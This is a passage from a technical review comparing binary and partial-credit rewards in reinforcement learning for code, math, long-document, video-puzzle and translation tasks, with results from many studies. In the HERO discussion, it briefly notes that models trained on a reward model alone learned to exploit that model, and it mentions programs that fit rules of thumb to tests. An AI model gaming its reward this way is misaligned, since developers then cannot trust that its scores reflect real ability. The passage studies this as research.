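| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With a single try, models trained with the two rewards score within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons, and Qwen3-4B scores 2.2 points higher with the binary reward. With 16 tries, all four comparisons favor the binary reward, by about 2 points. Partial credit may slightly narrow the range of programs a model writes, but the evidence is weak. After GRPO training, the DeepSeek model solved 15 test problems only with the binary reward and 8 only with the pass-rate reward. Chance alone would produce a split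 at least that uneven about one time in five.

Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first with the pass-rate reward than with the binary reward, but the binary reward later caught up. The early lead was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and RLOO does not.

The faster start did not increase the number of problems the model solved, which was the main benefit expected from partial credit. By the end of GRPO training, the DeepSeek model solved 2,650 of the training problems at least once under both rewards, 52 only with the binary reward, and 45 only with the pass-rate reward. It did not solve the other 774 under either reward.

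The researchers also tried two refinements on this model. One gives more weight to harder tests, an idea from *MiMo* (2025), which describes how Xiaomi trained a language model. MiMo's developers adapted the Olympiad's subtasks by sorting each problem's tests into difficulty levels, according to how often models pass them. They tried a soft reward, which divides each level's points equally among its tests, and a strict one, which sets a threshold at each level and gives that level's points only if the program passes every test in it and in all the easier levels. Suppose a problem has six easy tests, three medium ones and one hard one, and each level is worth a third of the reward. A program that passes all the easy tests and two of the medium ones has a pass rate of 0.8, but it gets 0.56 under the soft reward and 0.33 under the strict one.

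MiMo's developers did not publish enough detail for an exact copy, so Li and colleagues built an approximation. It reached a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, no better than the plain pass-rate reward. Their other refinement used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout.

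### Where partial credit pushes the model

Partial scores were common in the DeepSeek model's training. Of the groups with any difference in pass rate, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47% of the programs in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Because a shortage of partial scores was unlikely to explain a failure of partial credit, Li and colleagues examined the direction of the updates in three steps.

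1. They took a copy of the model from early in its training with the pass-rate reward and picked out problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. The binary reward teaches nothing from such groups.
2. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a program that did pass every test, and found one for 392 problems. This reference program was only a yardstick, and the model never trained on it.
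3. They made one small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs and measured whether the reference program became more probable.

For a small step of size η, the change in the log-probability of the reference program is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \,(s_i \cdot s_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *A*ᵢ is the advantage of failed program *i*, and *s*ᵢ and *s*_ref are the directions that make that program and the reference program more probable. The product in brackets is large when the two directions overlap. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if every failed program overlapped equally with the reference, their contributions would cancel. The change is positive only if programs with higher pass rates also tend to overlap more with the reference, so the probe in effect measures whether the pass rate rises with closeness to a correct answer.

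The changes clustered tightly around zero. When the researchers repeated the update with one failed program at a time, some programs in a group raised the probability of the reference and others lowered it, so the effects largely cancelled out.

As a check, they added a reworded copy of the reference program to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The reference then became noticeably more probable, whichever reward the other programs received. This confirms that the probe can detect a useful update, but the test is easy because the group now contains a near copy of the reference. The probe also tracks only one correct program per problem, written by a different model, so it could miss an update that makes some other correct program more probable.

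A program can pass more tests than another and still be further from an efficient solution. In one task, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, and give the remainder after division by 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into an enormous integer and then divided it by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it could earn a large positive advantage. Another program was closer to an efficient solution but scored lower because of a logical error, so training pushed the model away from it. The pass-rate reward here resembles the payment for the lesser result in the three-action contract, which mainly rewarded moderate work.

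To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the reference and explain why it failed. They counted a program as helpful if it needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, fitted a rule of thumb to the tests or was too slow. In 225 of the 392 problems, or 57.4%, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

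That figure is less bad than it sounds. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the instructions, and a stricter rubric lowered DeepSeek-R1's figure to 21.7%. The criterion is also easy to meet in a group of 16. If the pass rate gives each program the right sign 70% of the time, with independent errors, a group of eight helpful and eight harmful programs will still contain a conflict of this kind 89% of the time.

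Another of their measures is steadier. Among problems with both helpful and harmful programs, the best-scoring harmful one beat the best-scoring helpful one in 36.5% of cases, and this share stayed between 29% and 37% across all the judges and instructions. The helpful program scored at least as high in the remaining cases, roughly two thirds, so the pass rate carries some information about closeness to a correct program, but it is wrong often enough to be a weak guide.

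### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

Part of the trouble may come from the mix of easy and hard tests in each problem. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model Qwen3-8B passed each test in TACO, a collection of competition problems. On 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one.

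A test that every program passes does no harm, because subtracting the group mean cancels it. Tests that most programs pass but some fail can cause problems. With a hundred such tests, a program can gain more by passing a few extra easy ones than by solving the one hard case that separates a correct method from a faulty one. In contract theory terms, passing an easy test has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is poor evidence of a good method, yet the pass rate counts it as much as any other test.

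Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two failed programs for a problem that has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Each easy test has a pass rate of 95% across programs, and each hard test has a pass rate of 20%. The table adds each failed program's plain pass rate to their example.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
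| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Score with extra weight for hard tests | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Score that also corrects for the number of tests | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Extra weight for hard tests is not enough to put program B ahead, because there are ten times as many easy tests. The last row uses the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-2\rho_j}}{N(\rho_j)}$$

where ρⱼ is the share of the current group's programs that pass test *j*, and *N*(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of the problem's tests with a similar pass rate. The division makes a hundred equally easy tests count together for about as much as one. The method, VeRPO (verifiable dense reward policy optimization), adds this partial credit to a binary reward for passing every test. It recalculates the weights for each group, so a test loses weight as the model masters it.

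The weighting makes sense if solving hard cases is a better sign of progress than reliably solving easy ones. That is plausible for a slow program that fails only on large inputs, but less plausible for program B, which fails half of the easy cases.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems. In their main experiments, the model had up to four tries at each problem and saw the test results after each try. The table gives pass@1 on competition problems from the site Codeforces, where the method helped most.

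| Reward in training | Codeforces pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Pass rate only | 29.4% |
| Binary, ordinary GRPO | 31.6% |
| Binary, as VeRPO calculates it | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's binary reward plus the pass rate | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's corrected partial credit only | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's binary reward plus corrected partial credit | 40.4% |

The full method beats ordinary GRPO by 8.83 points. About 3 of those points come from changes other than partial credit, such as a small discount for needing more attempts. Adding the plain pass rate contributes 1 point, and correcting the weights contributes nearly 5 more. Averaged over six benchmarks, the full method's gain was 3.1 points with several attempts and 1.3 points with a single attempt in both training and testing. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.5 points on average.

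These results largely agree with Li and colleagues' on the plain pass rate, which by itself did worse than the ordinary binary reward on three of the five benchmarks in this comparison and slightly better on the other two. The results differ on whether better weights can make partial credit useful, but the two weighting schemes were also quite different. Li and colleagues fixed the difficulty of each test in advance and divided every problem's tests into thirds, so on a problem where nine tests in ten are easy, many easy tests would count as medium or hard. They also used the weighted score instead of the binary reward, whereas VeRPO adds the two together. When Wang and colleagues gave hard tests extra weight without the correction for numbers, the model reached only 35.2% on Codeforces, well short of the full method.

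### Levels that a program reaches in order

Partial credit need not come from counting tests. Xue, He and colleagues (2026), in *OceanCoder*, trained a model to write programs for OrcaFlex, software that engineers use to simulate moorings, pipelines and other structures at sea. Their reward has four levels:

- 0 if the code fails checks on its format, syntax or safety;
- 0.1 if it passes those checks but does not run properly or save usable files;
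- 0.4 if it runs and saves its files but fails an engineering check, for example because a cable has the wrong stiffness;
- 1 if it passes every check.

A program has to reach these levels in order, since nobody can check the engineering in a simulation that doesn't run. Reaching a higher level is therefore more likely to reflect real progress than passing a few more of a hundred similar tests.

The model was a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained on 12,000 worked examples. It solved 46.77% of 665 new tasks at the first attempt. Further training with the four-level reward raised this to 51.43%, while the same training with a binary reward resulted in 46.47%.

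The result is surprising because this model often succeeded. In the first third of its reinforcement learning with the four-level reward, 73% of its programs passed every check. Partial credit also made few extra groups informative. Rewards differed within 142 of 438 groups under the four-level reward and 118 under the binary one.

The four-level reward can also change what the model learns from groups that provide a training signal under both rewards. Suppose one of four programs passes everything, two run but fail an engineering check, and one does not run. Xue and colleagues subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the binary reward gives the successful program an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. With four levels, the advantages are 0.525, −0.075, −0.075 and −0.375, so training penalizes the program that does not run five times as heavily as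 each of the two that run but fail the check. Consistent with this, the share of programs that ran rose slightly after training with the four-level reward, from 69.2% to 70.5%, but fell to 67.4% after training with the binary one.

Nearly all the improvement came on familiar kinds of task. The success rate rose from 80.8% to 88.8% on tasks that differed from the worked examples only in their numbers. It rose only from 10.7% to 11.3% on tasks with a different structure, and from 1.8% to 3.5% on tasks from real engineering projects and technical documents. Partial credit seems to have made the model more careful at tasks it mostly knew how to do, but it did little for tasks the model usually failed.

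Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, used similar levels for a much weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Their reward gives credit for valid syntax, for running without a crash and for producing some output, and a separate term discourages unsafe code. The best schedule began with the binary reward and then switched to partial credit. After this training, 63% of the model's programs had valid syntax, compared with 27% when it trained with partial credit from the start. Training with only the binary reward made the model worse than before reinforcement learning.

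This is weak evidence about correctness, because even the best version passed at least one test on only 9 of 100 problems. An earlier pilot on the same model, *SecureCodeRL* (2026), used only 20 problems per model. It also counted programs that passed at least one test, because that measure is sensitive to early signs of learning, but a model can improve on this measure without ever writing a correct program.

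### Problems that a model never solves

Partial credit has succeeded most clearly on problems where the model never passes every test, so a pass-fail reward gives it no signal to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a set of programming tasks called DELTA. Some are based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions.

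In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern of colors. The model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries at each. The researchers trained it on 742 of them and compared three rewards. Each update used 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles.

- With the binary reward, the model learned nothing.
- With the pass-rate reward, its average score rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, while almost none of its programs passed every test.
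- With about 100 updates of the pass-rate reward followed by the binary reward, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test for roughly another 450 updates. The success rate then climbed abruptly, and the trained model solved the new puzzles of this family almost every time.

The warm-up needs to produce only a few successes. Each update uses 768 programs, so if one program in a thousand is correct, the batch has about a 54% chance of containing at least one. The binary reward can then make that solution more probable, and further successes follow. Putting earlier successes back into later groups made the sudden climb come sooner, which also suggests that the shortage of successes caused the delay.

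Training on the pass rate brought the model to the point where it could write correct programs, but gave it little incentive to turn a partly correct program into a fully correct one. The binary reward could then train it to pass every test, but would not have worked from the start. This order is the opposite of Sijwali and Saha's, which may reflect their aim of getting a very weak model to write valid code at all and their use of a different training method, PPO.

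A warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, but the model never wrote a correct program. Practice on easier puzzles of the right kind can also replace partial credit. The model mastered the original family with little other help after practising on basic puzzles and then a set about matching patterns, but not after a set of similar difficulty about comparing numbers.

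The two-stage reward that Li and colleagues tried has the same form as this warm-up but made no difference to their model. One likely reason is that their model could already solve most of its training problems, so it often earned the binary reward from the start. Another is the variety of problems. All the puzzles in one Manufactoria family can be solved with the same strategy, so a single discovery helps with hundreds of them, while solving one hard problem in a mixed collection may help with few others. Sun and colleagues make the related point that a large mixed collection dilutes the training on any single hard problem.

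Software repair is another case in which one reward was almost always zero. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model trained to fix bugs with a graded reward, from 0 to 1, based on how similar the text of its code changes was to that of changes made by human developers. The paper also describes a variant trained with a binary reward, given only for an exact match. The average binary reward was still near zero at the end of training, and this variant repaired less code than the model trained with the graded reward.

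We can learn little about test-based rewards from this comparison, because no program was run. Exact match is also an unreasonable standard, since it gives no credit for a correct repair that differs by a single character. Still, the result shows that even a rough graded reward can beat a pass mark that almost no attempt reaches.

In similar experiments, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that textual similarity between code changes was an unreliable guide when it fell below 0.5, and that adjusting for this improved training. It was more useful to have a language model score whether two changes had the same meaning, and this score remained informative even when the similarity was low. The graded reward helped most when low scores also tracked progress.

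### Testing the explanations

Model size does not explain why the studies disagree, since three of them used versions of Qwen3-4B. The model lost 2.2 points with the pass-rate reward in Li and colleagues' experiment and gained 3.5 points on average with VeRPO. On one family of Manufactoria puzzles, its success rate rose from zero to nearly 100%.

The starting success rate explains more of the results. It explains why the binary reward failed on the Manufactoria puzzles and in software repair, and why a warm-up added nothing where the model could already solve most problems. In another DELTA experiment, the same model could already write some correct programs that simulate a bouncing ball, and training with only the binary reward raised its success rate on these tasks to about 70%.

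VeRPO's gain may partly fit this explanation too. When Wang and colleagues trained with the binary reward, all the programs in a group received the same reward in 60% to 70% of groups, so partial credit could add a signal to many of them. But the plain pass rate also reduced that share substantially and still did worse than the binary reward on Codeforces. Having more groups with a signal therefore helped only when the signal favored the right programs.

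OceanCoder fits less well, since its model usually succeeded on its training tasks. Its short training may be the reason. The model learned from about 1,750 programs over 57 updates, while each of Li and colleagues' runs used roughly 450 times as many programs. In their experiments with GRPO, partial credit led early and the binary reward caught up later. Xue and colleagues' binary run had not improved on its starting point when it stopped, so their comparison may have ended while partial credit was only temporarily ahead. Training longer with each reward would show whether the gap lasts.

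A weak binary baseline matters in other studies too. Sijwali and Saha's binary run ended below its starting point, which suggests that training had gone wrong or that successes were too rare. Wang and colleagues' binary reward gained 3 points on Codeforces from changes unrelated to partial credit, more than a third of the method's total advantage there. Li and colleagues' study may instead understate the benefit of the pass-rate reward. They used the same settings for every reward, which is fair in one sense, but the pass-rate reward might have done better with its own.

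Luck could also account for some of the smaller differences. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how much their results vary between repeated training runs with the same reward. Xue and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 1 point, but it comes from testing the same trained model three times, not from three training runs.

Li and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much two runs can differ for reasons other than the reward. When they switched the DeepSeek model from GRPO to RLOO without changing the reward, its pass@1 changed by at most 0.4 points, but its pass@16 changed by 1.2 points with the binary reward and 1.5 with the pass-rate reward. The binary reward's 2-point lead at pass@16 is not much larger, though it appears in all four comparisons. VeRPO's average gain of 1.3 points with a single attempt is also small enough to need repeated runs. Luck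 is a less likely explanation for its 8.8-point gain on Codeforces, and less likely still for a model that goes from solving none of the Manufactoria puzzles in 128 tries to solving nearly all of them.

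## Experiments on other tasks: reasoning, long documents, translation and images

Programming problems come with tests, so a developer can give partial credit by counting how many a solution passes. Few other tasks have such a count. For some, a program can calculate how close an answer came, such as how many paragraphs of a scrambled document a model put back in the right place. For others, the developer needs another model to judge the failed answers, and that model makes mistakes. A calculated score avoids these mistakes but can still measure the wrong thing.

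### Credit that a program can calculate

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to restore long documents. They removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from a book, a scientific paper or a body of code, shuffled them, and had the model match each paragraph to its gap. The graded reward was the share of gaps filled correctly, provided the model used every paragraph exactly once. The binary reward required a perfect reconstruction.

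With two gaps, the pass-fail and graded rewards are identical, because a model that swaps the paragraphs gets both wrong. With eight gaps, a random order is perfect once in 40,320 tries, but it fills one gap correctly on average. In a group of eight random orders, the chance that any is perfect is about 0.02%, while the chance that their graded rewards differ is more than 99.9%. A real model does better than random guessing, and training started with two gaps and worked up to eight, so the model could learn under either reward before it reached the hardest documents.

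Xiao and colleagues trained two models on 14,000 documents and tested them on RULER, a benchmark of other long-text tasks, such as tracking variables and finding frequent words. The graded reward raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 58.8 to 67.1 and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M from 68.9 to 72.2. The binary reward worked about as well for Llama but clearly worse for Qwen. The researchers suspect that training became unstable because rewards were rare.

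The Qwen model was sensitive to other changes too. When the researchers gave all the training documents the same number of gaps, its score fell to about 65, below its starting point, even with the graded reward. The Llama model gained about 5 points under the same change. Qwen's poor result with the binary reward may therefore be due as much to the model as to the reward.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, compared the rewards on puzzles of very different difficulty. Their model receives a picture of a puzzle and generates a video of its solution, and a program checks the frames against the rules. In a maze, the path must reach the goal without crossing a wall. In FlowFree, paths must join pairs of colored dots and fill the grid. In Sokoban, a player must push boxes onto targets. Before training with either reward, the model had learned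 from videos of correct solutions and could solve 66.1% of the mazes, but only 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles and 2.9% of the Sokoban puzzles.

With the binary reward, success on mazes rose steadily to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps, while success on FlowFree stayed between 2.3% and 2.6%. The graded reward for FlowFree is a weighted sum of four measures, including how much of the grid the paths fill and whether the original dots are still in place. Training with graded rewards brought success to 72.2% on mazes, 7.9% on FlowFree and 6.1% on Sokoban. Since the test had 1,000 puzzles of each kind, the difference on mazes could easily be chance, but the difference on FlowFree is too large for that.

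The binary reward's complete failure on FlowFree is a little surprising. If every puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about a third of the groups of 16 videos would contain at least one correct solution. Perhaps the successes were concentrated on a few easy puzzles, which would leave the model nothing to learn from on the rest.

In an even simpler task, the researchers could measure success rates precisely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*, letter for letter. The binary reward required the exact line and took off a little for extra text. The graded reward used edit distance, the number of single characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the quotation:

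$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

| Model | Success before training | Binary reward | Edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The graded reward helped the two models that started with a small chance of success. It made little difference to Qwen2-7B, which produced the line often enough to learn from the binary reward, and it did not help Qwen3-8B, which never produced the line.

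Edit distance is exact, but it is an odd measure of progress on this task. A 680-character output that contains the whole 68-character quotation scores only 0.1, because the other 612 characters must be deleted. A short sentence about something else can score higher because it is roughly the right length and shares some letters with the quotation. If Qwen3-8B wrote long answers, nearly all of them would have scored close to zero regardless of content, which may be why the graded reward did not help.

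The edit-distance reward is also weak close to the goal, where one wrong letter lowers the reward by only 0.015. When Clay and colleagues first taught Qwen3-1.7B the line, so that it started at 14.0%, training with the binary reward raised it to 98.7%, and the edit-distance reward did worse. They suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the line exactly right.

### Credit from a judge

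In mathematics, the pass-fail verifier may be unreliable. A program that compares final answers can reject a correct one because it lists solutions in a different order or writes an expression in another form. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to problems where such differences can arise. The strictest rule-based program accepted only 10% of the correct answers, while the best accepted 68% of them and no wrong ones. A reward model, which scores each answer instead of passing or failing it, accepted 92% of the correct answers at a lenient cutoff, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

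Their method, HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), combines the two. The rule-based verifier first sorts a group of rollouts into passes and failures. The reward model's scores *s* then rank the answers within each set, so the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if the answer fails} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

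where the minimum and maximum come from the same set. With α and β at 0.05, failed answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. However much the reward model likes a failed answer, that answer can't overtake one that passed.

The narrow range limits the reward model's influence only when a group contains both passes and failures. If every answer fails, standard GRPO scales up the small differences between their rewards to the usual size, and the reward model alone determines the update. HERO therefore relies on the reward model most when the verifier gives no signal.

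Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems: one with easily checked answers, one with hard-to-check answers, and one with a mixture. The table shows average scores on both kinds of test, and includes a comparison in which an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave a pass or fail in place of the rules. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 48.2 on the easily checked tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

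| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Rules, pass-fail | Language model, pass-fail | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
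| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 64.1 |

HERO scores highest in every row. On a second model, OctoThinker-8B, it also beat both the reward model and the rules on every average, by 2 to 6 points. But in four of the six rows, the language model's pass-fail verdicts close more than half the gap between the rules and HERO. Much of the apparent benefit of grading may therefore come from a judge that recognizes correct answers in unusual forms.

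How HERO combines the scores also matters. On one test of 250 hard-to-check problems, the model scored 73.2 with HERO and 61.0 with the rule-based verifier alone. When the researchers instead added the verifier's verdict to the reward model's score, using three different weightings, it scored between 60.2 and 61.4. With the reward model alone, training on hard-to-check problems could collapse because the model learned to exploit the reward model.

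HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The score on the same test was 73.2 with this weight and 69.4 without it, but the gain is hard to interpret because standard GRPO's normalization cancels such a multiplier. The researchers may have applied the weight after normalization, or the gain could be luck, since 3.8 points is fewer than ten problems.

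A developer can also have a judge score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) did this for instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A language model turned each instruction into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. A judge answered the questions one by one, and the reward was the share answered yes. In the pass-fail version, the same judge gave a single verdict on the whole response.

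The judge was more accurate when it assessed one requirement at a time. When gpt-oss-20b gave a single verdict on the whole response, it accepted only 48% of the responses that met every requirement according to exact rules, and it rejected 66% of the others. Judging each requirement separately, it recognized 87% of those that a response met and 72% of those it missed. Averaging also helps, because if the errors are independent, the average of five verdicts has a variance of at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict.

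Partial credit has a cost, because it rewards responses that should have failed. Dash and colleagues derive conditions under which the checklist gives an update closer to the one from a perfect pass-fail judge. For a fully correct response, it is enough that the judge recognizes individual requirements at least as reliably as it recognizes complete success. For a faulty response that meets a share Δ of *K* requirements, the condition is

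$$\left(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

Here *q* is the share of faulty responses that the single verdict rejects, *q*′ is the share of missed requirements that the judge catches, and α′ measures how well the judge tells met requirements from missed ones (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). With this judge's error rates and five requirements, the condition holds for a faulty response that meets at most two requirements, but not for one that meets three or four. The mathematics therefore supports partial credit most clearly for responses that are far from correct.

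The researchers trained Command R7B, which scored 73.9 before training on IFEval, a test of instructions that exact rules can check. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the checklist reward raised the score to 84.2 and the single verdict raised it to 80.8. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the checklist reached 85.0 and the single verdict 85.6. The checklist helped with the weaker judge but made no clear difference with the stronger one. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so even the 3.4-point gap is uncertain.

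*OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used graded rewards to train a model to check whether a picture matches its description. The model splits the description into questions and answers each for a right-or-wrong reward. It also scores the whole picture, and earns more reward the closer that score is to the correct one. This model scored 0.684 on a test of visual checking, compared with 0.672 for one trained only to give true-or-false verdicts and 0.654 before training. The difference between the two trained models is small, and part of it may come from asking smaller questions, which still have binary rewards.

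### Credit for steps in a solution

A judge can give credit for the reasoning before the final answer. Clay and colleagues tried this on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The equation splits into two simpler ones that share the solution (0, 0), which counts only once, so the answer is 117.

A 32-billion-parameter model checked each attempt for five milestones, from choosing a suitable algebraic method to subtracting the double-counted solution. Credit rose from 0.05 for the early milestones to 0.25 for the last, so a model would gain little by stopping halfway. The correct answer earned 1, while an answer of 118, from a solution that omitted the subtraction, earned 0.6. Attempts lost credit for repeating steps or failing to present a final answer.

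The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested each with 128 attempts at the same problem.

| Starting model | Success before training | Final answer only | Credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Previously trained on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Previously trained to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Step credit made a large difference to the unmodified model and almost none to the one that already succeeded about a quarter of the time. The last model never gave the correct answer, but with step credit its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is what an attempt earns for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118. It seems to have learned nearly the whole solution and then stopped improving, much as the pass-rate reward levelled off on the Manufactoria puzzles.

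This demonstration took place under ideal conditions, since the researchers knew the solution, wrote the milestones for this one problem and tested the model on it again. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that rewards for steps have had mixed results elsewhere. A developer with thousands of problems would need a judge that can recognize progress toward solutions nobody has worked out in advance, and this experiment gives little evidence of how well such a judge would work.

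### Finer levels for translations

Partial credit did not help in a study of translation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, partly by having it translate English problems into those languages. The usual automatic scores for translations can miss errors that matter in mathematics. One of them, COMET, gave a higher score to a Korean version that turned a parallelogram into a quadrilateral than to an accurate one.

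Liu and colleagues therefore rewarded a translation if it left the problem solvable. The model tried to solve each translated problem six times, reasoning in English, and the translation earned 1 if at least one attempt succeeded. They compared this with a reward on three levels:

- 1 if the success rate was less than 20 percentage points below the rate for the English original, or above it;
- 0.5 if it was lower than that but not zero;
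- 0 if every attempt failed.

After training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 46.8% accuracy on mathematics in the five languages with the three-level reward and 47.4% with the binary reward. This 0.6-point difference on one model is too small to show that the extra level reduced accuracy, but the extra level did not improve it.

Liu and colleagues suggest noise as a plausible explanation, because each success rate comes from only six attempts. A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a translation is perfect and the model solves the problem half the time in either language. All six attempts at the translation fail only 1.6% of the time, so the binary reward is nearly always right. The researchers used only problems that the model had solved in English at least twice in six attempts. Even with that filter, the two measured rates can differ by chance, and the three-level reward would give this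 perfect translation only half credit about 20% of the time.

Making the pass mark more accurate worked better than adding a level. A correct translation can earn 0 because the problem is too hard for the model in any language. Requiring the model to first solve the English original at least twice in six attempts cut the share of correct translations that earned 0 from 31.3% to 5.2%. The final score rose from 44.1% to 45.8%, even without the other improvements.

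Hints are another remedy, besides partial credit, when every attempt fails. When all the model's answers to a problem in a language such as Thai were wrong, the researchers gave it the opening of a correct English solution as a hint and let it try again. At least one new answer was correct in 70% to 80% of these cases. Adding only the hints to the same starting method raised the score from 44.1% to 46.5%, although the model received no hints in the final test.

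### Whether grading helps most when success is rare

The mathematics of learning suggests that partial credit should matter most when a model rarely succeeds. Liu and colleagues offer another argument for the same prediction in their work on images. Take two answers that meet different numbers of requirements. A graded reward always ranks the better one higher, but a binary reward does so only if one of the two meets every requirement. If *q*ₖ is the probability that an answer meets exactly *k* of *K* requirements, the binary reward ranks a share

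$$\frac{2q_K(1 - q_K)}{1 - \sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

of these pairs correctly. Suppose there are four requirements and the failures are spread evenly over zero to three. The share is then 5% when 2% of answers meet all four, 73% when half of them do, and 96% when nine in ten do. So there is a lot for grading to add at low success rates and very little at high ones.

The experiments mostly fit this prediction. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single study that change only the difficulty or the starting model. Graded rewards helped on FlowFree but not on mazes. They also helped the two models that rarely produced the film quotation and the model that rarely solved the competition problem, but not the versions that succeeded more often at the start.

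However, the starting success rate alone doesn't reliably predict how much a model will learn. Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time and learned it almost perfectly from the binary reward, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% on the competition problem and reached only 10.2%. A single success may be easier to repeat when the answer is one fixed sentence than when it is a chain of reasoning. Every model that started with no successes ended with none, whichever reward it received, except on the Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit helped a model start succeeding.

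Graded rewards also sometimes helped when success was already common. Command R7B started at 73.9 on IFEval, and the model in the HERO study could already solve about half of the test problems. In both studies the pass-fail verdict was often wrong. The 20-billion-parameter judge rejected half of the fully correct responses, and the mathematics rules missed correct answers in unusual forms. A pass-fail reward can therefore be a poor signal because success is rare or because the verifier misses it, and partial credit can help with either problem. A better verifier would also solve the second, as the results with the 120-billion-parameter judge and with the language model's pass-fail verdicts suggest.

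### Whether the grades must track progress

In the ranking argument, an answer's true quality is the number of requirements it meets, so a reward that counts them is correct by definition. In practice, someone has to choose the requirements and judge whether an answer meets them. Dash and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing only the checklist. The table shows Command R7B's IFEval score after 200 training steps, starting from 73.9 in each case.

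| Source of the checklist | 20-billion-parameter judge | 120-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B itself | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true requirements | 85.9 | 86.6 |

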